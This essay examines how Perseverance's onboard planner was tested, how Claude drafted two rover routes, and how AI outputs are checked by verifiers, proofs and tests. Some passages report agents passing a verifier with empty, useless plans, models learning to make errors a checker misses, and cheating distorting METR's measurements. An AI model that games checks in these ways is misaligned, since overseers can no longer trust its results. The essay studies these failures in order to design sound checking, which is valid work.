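Reich and Chien did not want to rely on scenario tests the way the Earth Observing One team had, partly because the rover's schedule branches so often. Each activity can end early, on time, late or in failure. Ten activities therefore have 4^10, or about a million, combinations of outcomes, without counting differences in temperature and battery charge, and replaying one day tests only one of them.

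The planner also controls more of the spacecraft, including when the rover sleeps and when its heaters run. The rover has to sleep because staying awake uses more power than its source supplies. An error in either schedule could drain the battery or leave a motor too cold, so the tests had to cover how the planner interacts with the battery estimate, heating, radio contacts and fault protection.

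The team therefore put most of its effort into functional tests, each aimed at one capability, such as sharing heat between activities or handing over from one day's plan to the next. It grouped related tests into "verification activities" and kept a matrix showing which verification activities provided evidence for each requirement. The test cases still resembled expected days on Mars where practical.

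Scenario tests came second, and the team had better material for them than any earlier project had. Engineers could convert plans the rover had already carried out on Mars into the planner's format, and they had records of activity durations, motor temperatures and battery charge. Because they had this data, they dropped a planned set of tests with randomly drawn values. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

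Past plans have a weakness as test cases because operators wrote them for fixed sequences, with long gaps between activities, and the planner is designed to close those gaps. The Remote Agent team had found that its planner struggled when a new scenario removed the gaps in the old one. Perseverance's functional tests reduce this risk because engineers could construct crowded days that no operator had yet tried, but the tests cover only the days that engineers thought of.

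### Inside the test campaign

One group of tests covered dependencies between activities. An operator can require that an earlier activity has succeeded, that it has finished whether or not it succeeded, or that it has either finished or was never scheduled. In one test, activity C required A to succeed and B to finish. An engineer sent a command that made A fail. The planner correctly dropped C, and two later activities still ran because they required only that C had finished or was never scheduled. The drive team intended to use this pattern so that one failure would not cancel the rest of the day's activities.

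Another test covered an activity that depends on one that doesn't exist. Suppose activity B may run only if activity X is not in the schedule, and no activity X exists. The condition seems to be true, but the software treats it as false and leaves B out. A tester relying on common sense would have reported a bug, but a requirement specifies this result. The requirement probably protects against mistyped activity numbers, which could otherwise make a safety condition true by accident.

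The tests ran on four systems, which differ in how much of the rover is real.

| Test system | Real parts | Simulated parts | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planning software | Everything else | Drafting and refining test cases |
| Workstation test set | All flight software | Computer, battery, heat, motors, instruments | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission system testbed | Flight software and flight computer | Battery, heat, motors, instruments | Timing, and heating while the rover sleeps |
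| Vehicle system testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Nothing | Complete days with real drives and imaging |

The workstation system ran six to eight times faster than real time. Even so, a test of three Martian days took at least nine hours, so the team wrote software to prepare, run and clean up after tests without an engineer present.

An engineer wrote down the expected outcome of each case, looked through the data for anything unexplained, and presented the findings to reviewers. An automatic checker like the Remote Agent team's would have let Perseverance's team run many more cases, but an engineer who studies 182 cases closely may notice odd behaviour that breaks no written constraint.

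Reich and Chien report 35 completed verification activities and 182 test cases, which led to 59 problem reports, or about one for every three cases. Parjan and Gaines counted 32 verification activities and 57 anomalies for the first release alone. If the two counts are comparable, nearly all the problems were found before the planner first went into regular use.

Several of the critical problems concerned heating, which has many special cases. If a warm-up overlaps with the rover's sleep, control passes from the main computer to another unit. If a warm-up stops halfway, the sensor reading doesn't show how far the heat has spread into the part. To test these cases, engineers fed false temperatures to the software and changed its heating tables.

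After programmers fixed a problem, the engineer repeated the scenario that had exposed it. For the next software release, the team reran a large part of its earlier tests and looked for differences. The Remote Agent team did not have time for this, but Perseverance could still operate the old way, so its team had no launch date or encounter to meet.

### From the testbed to Mars

The team also rehearsed complete days on the Earth rover in July and November 2022, ran three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023, and held a last rehearsal on Earth that August. The first release took over on 5 October 2023. When the rover finished early, this release mostly let it sleep and save the energy for later days. A second release would use the saved energy for extra activities the same day.

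This order limited the harm an undiscovered error could do, because a planner that mainly lengthens the rover's naps is less risky than one that adds work to the afternoon. The drawback, Parjan and Gaines reported, was that the rover initially wasted about a fifth of the energy it saved, because of limits on the battery's charge. One early gain was a drive that went 70 metres further than predicted and freed a whole Martian day for other work.

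Operators returned to fixed sequences once, from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars.

### Sixteen schedules a day

Operators on Earth could not review each schedule before the rover used it. Up to early 2025, the planner ran between 5 and 55 times a Martian day, and about 16 times on average. At Mars's distance in December 2025, a signal takes about 20 minutes each way. If the rover sent each new schedule to Earth and waited for approval, the delay would be about 40 minutes per schedule, or 10 hours and 40 minutes on an average day. On a day with 55 schedules, the total delay would be longer than the day. These figures assume instant review and constant contact with Earth, although the rover has only a few radio contacts a day.

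Operators can review the constraints before sending them, and the schedules afterwards. The rover sends down a summary of the schedules, with the conditions at the start and end of each. A tool on the ground can rerun the planner's code from the same starting conditions and show every step the planner took. This helps explain a strange schedule, but because the tool runs the same code, it will reproduce an error without flagging it.

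A program on the rover could check a schedule much faster than people on Earth. Neither Reich and Chien nor Parjan and Gaines mention an independent checker between the planner and the executive, but they don't rule one out. They describe the executive checking each activity when it comes due. The executive tests whether the activity's dependencies hold and the necessary resources are available, and it can delay or refuse the activity. If it refuses, the planner builds a new schedule.

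For heating, the executive's check is better than a check of the schedule would be. A plan checker that used the planner's warm-up table would repeat any error in it, whereas the executive reads the motors' actual temperature and can extend the heating. If the table gives 40 minutes and a cold morning needs 60, the error delays the drive by 20 minutes but doesn't make the rover drive with cold motors.

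Dependencies have no such protection. If an operator chooses the wrong kind, such as "finished" where the team meant "succeeded", no sensor reading reveals the mistake, and both the planner and the executive will follow the wrong dependency.

Like the executive's checks on Earth Observing One, the check at the start of an activity does not look far ahead, so it can't replace a check of the whole schedule. An independent checker would have to recalculate the battery's charge through every nap and the temperature of every heated part. It would need its own tables to avoid repeating errors in the planner's, and the team would have to develop and test part of the rover's thermal model again.

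### The record so far

By 29 January 2025 the planner had controlled the rover for 429 Martian days under 257 plans from Earth. Reich and Chien count 6,917 planner runs and 7,810 activities, so the rover revised its schedule almost once per activity. In that time it drove 13 kilometres, took more than 70,000 images and collected four rock cores. Six in-flight anomalies involved the planner, about one every 72 Martian days, and none made the operators return to fixed sequences.

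Reich and Chien do not break the six anomalies down by cause, so it is unclear from the count whether errors in the domain model were the main cause, as they had been on Earth Observing One, and how many of the anomalies an independent checker would have prevented.

Even if none of the 6,917 schedules was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous schedules could still be as high as one in 2,300, at 95% confidence and assuming the schedules were independent. At 16 schedules a day, that is about one every 144 Martian days. The actual evidence is somewhat weaker, because schedules from the same day share most of their activities. Testing and the executive's checks give further reason for trust, but they don't produce a number that could be combined with this one.

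At the same pace, the planner would have run about 16,000 times by October 2026. That month, Chien, Francis and Gaines reported in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that the rover's idle time had fallen significantly since the change. Chien and Gaines had worked on the planner. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) covered a paper that reported a gain of more than 10% in science productivity. A gain of that size over the three years since October 2023 would equal more than a hundred extra Martian days of work at the old rate.

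A productivity gain is relevant to whether the testing was worth the effort, but it isn't evidence of safety, since a planner could also save time by cutting safety margins. The rover is expected to work until at least 2028, so the benefit can keep growing without another test campaign of the same size.

### Two routes drafted by Claude

The onboard planner decides when the rover drives, but people on Earth have usually planned the route. They study images from orbit and from the rover's cameras, then set waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, Perseverance can steer itself with AutoNav, software that uses the camera images to look for a safe path around obstacles.

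JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) announced a trial in which generative AI chose the waypoints. By then, the onboard planner had been scheduling the rover's days for two years, and AutoNav had been choosing paths for longer. The drive was a first because a general-purpose model, which JPL hadn't built for this job, did the route planning that a human specialist normally does.

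According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving rovers. Claude then analysed images from an orbiting camera and, according to JPL, data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised the result and revised it. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format designed for Mars rovers.

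The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later. The second drive took two and a half hours.

Engineers checked the routes by running the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, which JPL calls its digital twin, and examining over 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings that the rover would send home. The drivers also reviewed the routes and found little to change, except in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Images from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.

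JPL announced that the route was created without input from human route planners, using the same imagery and data they use. But Anthropic reported that the drivers adjusted the route and had images that Claude lacked. Anthropic's account is more likely to be right on these details, because a company has little reason to invent a correction to its own product's work.

The two approaches differ at almost every step.

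| | Onboard planner | Claude's routes |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Times for activities, sleep and heating | Waypoints and driving commands |
| Where and how often | On Mars, about 16 times a day | On Earth, for two drives |
| Evidence about the software before use | Termination proof, 182 test cases, trials on Mars | None in either account |
| Check before the output takes effect | Executive tests each activity when it is due | Simulation and human review of the route |
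| Protection during the activity | Executive and fault protection | AutoNav and fault protection |
| Effect of a slow check | Lost working time | Later transmission, within a daily deadline |

The bottom row accounts for much of the difference. Operators prepare a drive on Earth before the rover needs it, so people have time to inspect it. They don't have time to inspect a schedule that the planner creates during the Martian day.

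### What the simulation could not show

JPL's simulator does less than a sound checker. It predicts what the rover will do if it carries out the commands on modelled terrain, and engineers compare the prediction with what they consider acceptable. The result depends on the map, the rover model and the limits people set for each reading.

The figure of 500,000 variables is weak evidence of how thorough the check was, because it counts readings rather than the situations tested. A single simulated drive on firm ground can yield hundreds of thousands of acceptable readings without testing what happens if the wheels slip. In their accounts, neither JPL nor Anthropic gives the number of simulated runs or says whether engineers varied the ground between them. JPL presents the simulation as a way to confirm that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes it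 as a check on the rover's position and on hazards along the route, which is much harder to do than checking compatibility.

Earlier, in the summer of 2023, the rover crossed a boulder field known as Snowdrift Peak. Clarksville Online's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Maximizes Scientific Research on Mars with Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the straight-line route as 520 metres and the distance driven as 759 metres, 46% more. Much of the difference came from AutoNav steering around rocks that were not visible in the orbital images people had used to plan the route. A simulation built only on those images would have left out these rocks.

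Claude's routes also relied on images from orbit. If the simulator took its terrain from the same source, a missing rock would have been a shared-model error that neither Claude nor the simulator could detect. The drivers could see the ripples because they also had images from the rover's own cameras. With this better information about the ground, their review found something that Claude had handled less precisely.

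AutoNav provides another check by looking at the ground as the rover arrives, so the rover does not follow exactly the path that engineers simulated. JPL's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes separately. As with a flexible plan, a review before the drive therefore has to establish that the whole corridor is safe, including anywhere AutoNav might divert.

Sand is a greater worry than rocks. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. The simulator can include a model of wheel slip, but the model relies on measurements from ground that may differ from the ground ahead.

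The order of the steps also matters, because the rover should run the same commands that passed the check. The drivers changed Claude's route, and neither account makes clear whether they simulated the draft or the corrected version. JPL's statement that it checked the variables before sending the commands is consistent with both. The difference may be slight for a small refinement between two ripples, but requiring drivers to simulate the final commands would take little extra work and remove the doubt.

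### Did the model make the drives riskier?

Engineers run the same simulation every day on routes drafted by people. By that reasoning, it does not matter who drafted a route that passes the check, and Claude's drives were no riskier than others. Necula made the same argument for programs from untrusted sources, and it holds to the extent that the check would catch the author's mistakes.

JPL's process developed around human mistakes. Experienced drivers know what errors their colleagues make and where to look for them. A language model could make different ones, such as misreading a shadow as bare rock or writing a fluent justification for a bad route. Reviewers may also look less carefully at a route that seems well made. Neither account reports any such error, but two short drives could reveal little about how common they are. If one draft in ten contained a serious mistake, two drafts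 would both be sound 81% of the time.

Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect Claude to cut the time for planning a route in half. The estimate doesn't separate time saved in drafting from time saved in review. Drivers who check a route by studying the ground as closely as before, with images that the model did not see, repeat much of the original work. Skimming the route saves more time but makes them rely more on Claude. In principle, it would be straightforward to measure how well drivers review routes by planting errors in some of them and counting how many the drivers catch, which is how Feather tested the Remote Agent's plan checker.

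It is also unclear whether the process would work for longer drives. JPL hopes generative AI will help rovers cover kilometres at a time with less work for operators. The drivers corrected Claude's draft using images from the rover's cameras, which see only nearby ground. On a longer drive, more of the route would lie beyond those images. For that part, reviewers would have to rely on the same orbital view as the model, and AutoNav would have to do more.

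### Later use

Ten months after the trial, specialists at NASA still chose the waypoints in ordinary operations, and AutoNav drove about 90% of the distance between them (Paul, 2026, *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record*). By then the rover had driven 28.1 miles (45 kilometres), further than any other vehicle on another world.

Verma, the chief engineer for robotic operations at JPL, wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026) that her team was exploring using generative models to direct AutoNav. The team had also raised the limits on how far the rover may drive, after running thousands of simulations.

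Those simulations tested whether AutoNav can be trusted over longer distances in general, using thousands of runs under varied conditions. The check on Claude's routes was narrower and was meant to establish whether one set of commands was acceptable before a drive. JPL has continued to test the software itself for the part of the system that acts out of reach of any reviewer.

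## Checking AI outputs instead of verifying AI systems

Claude, which drafted two of Perseverance's routes, is a neural network. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and no single number stands for a rule that an engineer could compare with a requirement. JPL's engineers could reason about the onboard planner's algorithm and prove that the planner always stops. Nobody can similarly prove that a large language model always returns a good route, so people check the routes.

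Researchers have proved narrower properties of smaller networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did so for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so there are up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of neuron states. The tool excluded most of them without examining them one by one. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared such tools since 2020, and they now handle much larger networks. A typical problem is to prove that no small change to a given image alters the label the network gives it. The proof covers only images close to that one and doesn't establish that the label was right.

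Verifying a general-purpose model, in the sense used for planners, would require defining a correct answer to every request a user might send. Checking outputs requires such definitions only for the kinds of request people intend to check.

### A language model in the planner's place

The soundness argument for checking holds for any planner, even one that chooses activities at random. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) applied it to large language models (LLMs), the kind of network behind chatbots, and proposed a planning loop that uses them.

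1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. It converts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. The checkers examine the plan. For problems written in PDDL, one of them can be VAL, the validator from the planning competitions.
4. If a checker rejects the plan, a controller program turns the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. When every checker of correctness accepts the plan, the loop returns it.

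An objection can be a rejection without explanation, a single error or a full list of errors. People stay outside the loop. They approve the domain model once per domain and clarify the goals once per problem.

On its own, GPT-4 produced a correct plan for about 12% of the planning problems that Kambhampati and colleagues gave it. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate reached 82% in Blocks World, where a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, and 70% in Logistics, where trucks and aircraft deliver packages. The rate was only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and objects. Renaming them makes no difference to an ordinary planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues took the drop as a sign that GPT-4 was recalling plans more than constructing them.

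Every plan the loop returned had passed VAL, in the renamed domain as in the others. But the loop converged less often in the renamed domain. It returned no plan for nine out of ten problems there, which is the same outcome as a planner running out of time.

The checker has to be a separate program. Kambhampati and colleagues asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a graph so that no two joined points shared a colour, and then to judge its own answers. GPT-4 was no better at judging colourings than at finding them. Letting it revise its work lowered the success rate, because it rejected correct colourings and then produced wrong ones.

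The claim in the paper's title concerns the models of 2023 and 2024, and later models plan much better. But even a model that plans correctly 98 times in 100 needs a checker if either of the other two plans could destroy a spacecraft.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the language model can also help write the domain model that VAL uses, with experts approving the result. This weakens the check, because the language model can put the same mistake into both the plan and the rules, and then only the experts can catch it.

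### From correct plans to safe effects

VAL checks a plan against the rules of a small, closed world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the real world. Their scheme has three components: a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; a world model, which predicts the effects of the system's outputs; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can cover only the system's outputs, so the network that produces them doesn't need to be interpretable.

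The world model is what spacecraft engineers call a domain model, but with a wider scope. Without a world model, a verifier can compare an output only with the request. For example, it can confirm that a command to a robot arm has a valid format, but not that the arm will miss the person standing next to it.

A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the loss. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, behaviour that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

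(1 − ε)^n.

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the bound is 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. A proof about a short drive can therefore give much stronger assurance than a proof about a year of operations that uses the same model.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list a range of possible behaviours and that the verifier require safety under all of them. A robot arm might have to stay clear of a person who could step in any direction at up to two metres a second. This doesn't require predicting accurately what the person will do, but the arm will often stop unnecessarily.

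A common objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate models are possible. This second reply is weaker because the system's ability to predict the world could come from a network that nobody can interpret, whereas the proposal works best with a model that experts can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and interpretability may sometimes conflict.

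### Agents that plan space missions

The 2024 papers mostly set out positions. In *AstroAgentBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the arrangement on problems much closer to spacecraft operations. The benchmark has seven kinds of task, including scheduling Earth observations, booking time on ground antennas, and designing a set of satellites that revisits its targets often enough. They ran five agents, each a language model combined with software that lets it read files, write programs and run them. Each agent had two hours per case for 35 cases.

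An agent submits its plan as a file, and a separate program, the verifier, checks it. The agent is not allowed to submit claims about what a satellite can see or how much ground it covers. The verifier calculates these from the orbits, then tests timing, camera angles, battery charge and other limits. The agent can run a copy of the verifier any number of times while it works, but the official verdict comes after the agent has stopped.

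| Agent | Valid plans, of 35 | Valid plans that scored zero | Runs that produced output before reading the task document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 1 | 17 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 4 | 6 |
| OpenCode with MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 6 | 15 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 175 runs, 22 ended without a valid plan and 16 produced a valid plan that scored zero. Another five produced useless plans that passed the verifier and scored about 21 out of 100. These were all five cases of one task, photographing regions in strips. Claude Opus 4.6 invented field names for its schedules, so the verifier recognised no actions and treated the schedules as empty. An empty schedule breaks no constraint, and the scoring formula rewards unused actions and full batteries. In total, at least 43 runs, about a quarter,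 produced nothing of use. The battery check guarded against this by also testing the goals.

Feedback from the verifier helped agents that could act on it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own program to calculate orbits and produced a plan that looked correct. The verifier reported that a camera was pointing 30.041 degrees from the vertical, when the limit was 30. The agent concluded that its calculation did not match the verifier's, replaced it, and finished with a valid set of ten satellites. But on a communications relay task, MiniMax M2.7 ran the verifier about 19 times per case and still scored zero every time.

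Some failures came from the task description. One task required an agent to photograph each target from two angles to make a stereo image. The document gave a formula for tilting the camera sideways but didn't make clear which side was positive. Kimi K2.6 used the opposite convention from the verifier, so the photographs didn't overlap, though the verifier accepted them individually. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign, coverage rose from under 2% to 89% in one case and from under 1% to 97% in another. The agent had solved the problem well but misread the task, as Perseverance's planner would if an operator wrote "finished" instead of "succeeded".

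The best agents matched or beat conventional solvers on several tasks. For ground antennas, GPT-5.4 averaged 69 points against 62 for the best published solvers, but for stereo images it averaged 69 against 96. With only five cases per task, small differences mean little, and the solvers' results aren't the best possible. Wang and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on such agents directly in operations, and called for expert review, certified planning software, independent verification and human authority over decisions.

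### Safe trajectories that nobody ordered

A verifier needs a record of what the user wanted, and often the only one is a sentence in ordinary language. *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for spacecraft that approach and inspect another spacecraft. A typical command is to drift towards the target, stay near it for one orbit, withdraw in a given direction, save fuel and finish within five orbits.

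The language model only translates the command into a form with fields for manoeuvres, durations, positions and priorities, and leaves blank any field the command doesn't mention. Ordinary software fills in the blanks from a list of permitted manoeuvres. An optimiser then calculates a trajectory that obeys orbital mechanics and stays outside a zone of 30 to 50 metres around the target, even if the craft loses control and drifts for an orbit.

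Takubo and colleagues measured translation errors on three sets of 100 commands, writing the correct form first and generating each command from it. GPT-5.6 Terra filled in the whole form correctly for 98% of the commands in each set. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to be a candidate for running on a spacecraft, did so for 70% to 78%.

They then gave the small model a verifier, which checked that each form had the right structure and that its manoeuvres could follow one another. When the verifier found an error, the model could revise the form. On the development set, correct translations rose from 75% to 88% with up to two revisions, and allowing five brought no further gain. Most of the remaining errors passed the verifier's checks because the form was well-formed and described a possible mission, but not the one in the command.

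This gap is clearest for a translator that used fixed rules instead of a language model. When it was given 100 commands in a terse radio style that its rules were not written for, the optimiser produced trajectories for 85 of them, but only 60 matched the command. The other 25 met the optimiser's safety constraints but did not do what was commanded.

These tests were simulations with commands generated from templates, which are probably easier to translate than the sentences of a hurried operator.

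### Strong and weak checkers

Mathematics has the strongest checkers available for AI output, including Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many accompanied by Lean proofs. A reader who trusts Lean does not need to trust the model that found such a proof.

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a theorem about numbers greater than ten is mistakenly stated for numbers both greater than and less than ten. No number meets that condition, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. The Remote Agent's plan checker separately listed passes that occurred only because a condition was never met. To catch this kind of error in a theorem, a mathematician has to read the statement and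 its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

Test suites, the usual checkers for programs, run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark for AI programmers, are broken. OpenAI has an interest in the finding because its own models compete on such benchmarks, but anyone can inspect the public tasks. A faulty test can reject a correct program or accept a wrong one. Only wrong acceptances threaten safety, but wrong rejections still do damage because people who see correct programs rejected learn to ignore the checker.

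| Checker | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | The proof follows from the formal statement and definitions | The statement may not be the intended one |
| Plan verifier, as in AstroAgentBench | The plan meets the coded constraints | The constraints, the physical model, or the plan's usefulness |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the tests | Its behaviour on any other input, or the tests themselves |
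| Simulation and human review, as for Claude's routes | Reviewers saw nothing unacceptable on the modelled ground | Anything the map leaves out or the reviewers overlook |
| A language model judging an answer | The model approved the answer | The answer, since the judge may share the author's mistakes |

Only the proof checker is strictly sound, and only for the formal statement. Checkers further down the table cover more of what people ask AI systems to do, but their acceptance is weaker evidence that an output is correct.

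### Where the parallel with planners fails

Checking an output requires a specification, which some tasks lack. Requirements for a rover's drive fit on a few pages, but it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, an example from Dalrymple and colleagues. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would be easier to write, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. For such requests, a checker can at best test a substitute, such as the absence of certain instructions.

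Developers often train language models by rewarding outputs that a checker accepts, so a model can learn to make errors that the checker misses. Bugs in Perseverance's planner, by contrast, have no connection to the gaps in whatever checks its schedules.

Suppose that 10 of a model's first 100 outputs are correct and 90 are wrong, and the checker catches 89 of the wrong ones, missing about 1% of the errors. Training then rewards the 11 accepted outputs and discourages the rest. If training works perfectly and keeps the accepted outputs in the same proportions, the model ends up producing only outputs like those 11. Its accuracy rises from 10% to 91%, but the checker now catches none of the remaining errors, even though its code hasn't changed. Real training is less tidy, and the wrong outputs could take a larger share if they are easier to produce than the correct ones.

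This affects every checker in the table except a sound one with the right specification, which has no gaps for the planner to learn to exploit. Estimates of the other checkers' reliability made before the training can no longer be trusted.

Cheating by AI models already disrupts measurement of their abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored cheating. A checker has to make the same kind of decision about whether a result counts as a success.

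A plan is complete before it is carried out, so a checker can inspect all of it. An AI agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so there may never be a complete plan to check. A program can check each action, as Earth Observing One's executive did, but an action can pass its own check and still lead to a state in which a later check must fail. In the battery example, the executive allowed the rover to take an image that it then could not send. Some actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, are also hard to undo if a later check finds a mistake.

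Small miss rates also add up. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and escapes the check, an agent that takes 200 actions per run will take at least one such action in 18% of its runs.

An agent that can run programs may share a computer with its checker, so the separation between them becomes part of the trusted base. AstroAgentBench avoids this by scoring the final file after the run, which works only if the agent's actions have no effects until then.

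When no program can check an AI system's outputs, people must, and He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that review then becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a specialist takes four hours to draft a route and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If an AI system drafts routes instantly, the work per route falls from five hours to one. It can fall further only if reviewers spend less time on each route, which weakens the check. Spacecraft operators seldom met this limit because they had few plans to review and a fixed number of spacecraft to fly.

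### Replies from defenders of checking

Defenders can answer the objection that specifications are lacking by limiting their claim to narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers routinely write safety specifications for collision avoidance, controllers that keep a machine within safe limits, and medical device software. They rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything humans might want. Spacecraft flight rules belong at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for a few limited properties.

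In such a domain, people can sometimes check a whole strategy before using any of it. *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) does this for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure Earth's gravity. One has a broken accelerometer, and a thruster leak wastes fuel. The method uses a model that includes the chances of high or low solar activity to calculate a policy, which is a table of which action to take in every situation. It accepts the policy only if the probability of never entering an unsafe state is high enough.

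This check also needs to be verified, because the published formula for that probability uses the safest action available at each step, not the action the policy would take. If the policy chooses an action that is 95% safe because it yields better data, when another action is 99.9% safe, the formula gives 99.9%. If the program follows the formula, it calculates how safe the satellites could be, not how safe the policy makes them. Rommel and colleagues could correct the error by replacing one term, and readers can find the error because the specification and the model are written out.

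Another reply is to reject by default, so that the checker accepts only plans it can establish are allowed. If its designers forget an entry, it will reject a good plan. That mistake is safer than accepting a harmful plan, which a checker that looks for forbidden things will do if its designers forget a rule. It is also easier to notice, because someone complains. Rejecting by default loses more good work, as happened on Earth Observing One, and how much that matters depends on the fallback. In many uses of AI, a rejection does less harm than it would in spaceflight. When an AI-written program fails its check, for example, the old program usually keeps running.

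This policy doesn't work for chatbots that answer open questions, because nobody can list the acceptable answers. It also doesn't solve the problem in OrbitTAMP, where the wrong trajectories used only permitted manoeuvres.

The remaining reply is to test the AI system as thoroughly as possible and check its outputs as well. The results from OrbitTAMP support this. Verifier feedback reduced the small model's errors from 25 in 100 to 12 and then stopped helping. The larger model made two errors in 100 on the same commands without any feedback. It also made fewer errors in meaning, which the verifier could not detect, so a better generator reduced the risk when a better checking loop no longer could.

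Testing also provides numbers that checking alone does not. The number of rejections shows how many errors the checker catches but not how many it misses. Estimating the misses requires planting known errors, as Feather did with the Remote Agent's checker, or judging a sample of accepted outputs by a different method. Developers who train a model against one checker can keep another out of training and use it only for measurement. In the example with 100 outputs, the original checker would find no errors after training, while an independent one could show that an eleventh of the outputs were wrong. The independent checker could no longer do this if developers began to train on its verdicts too.
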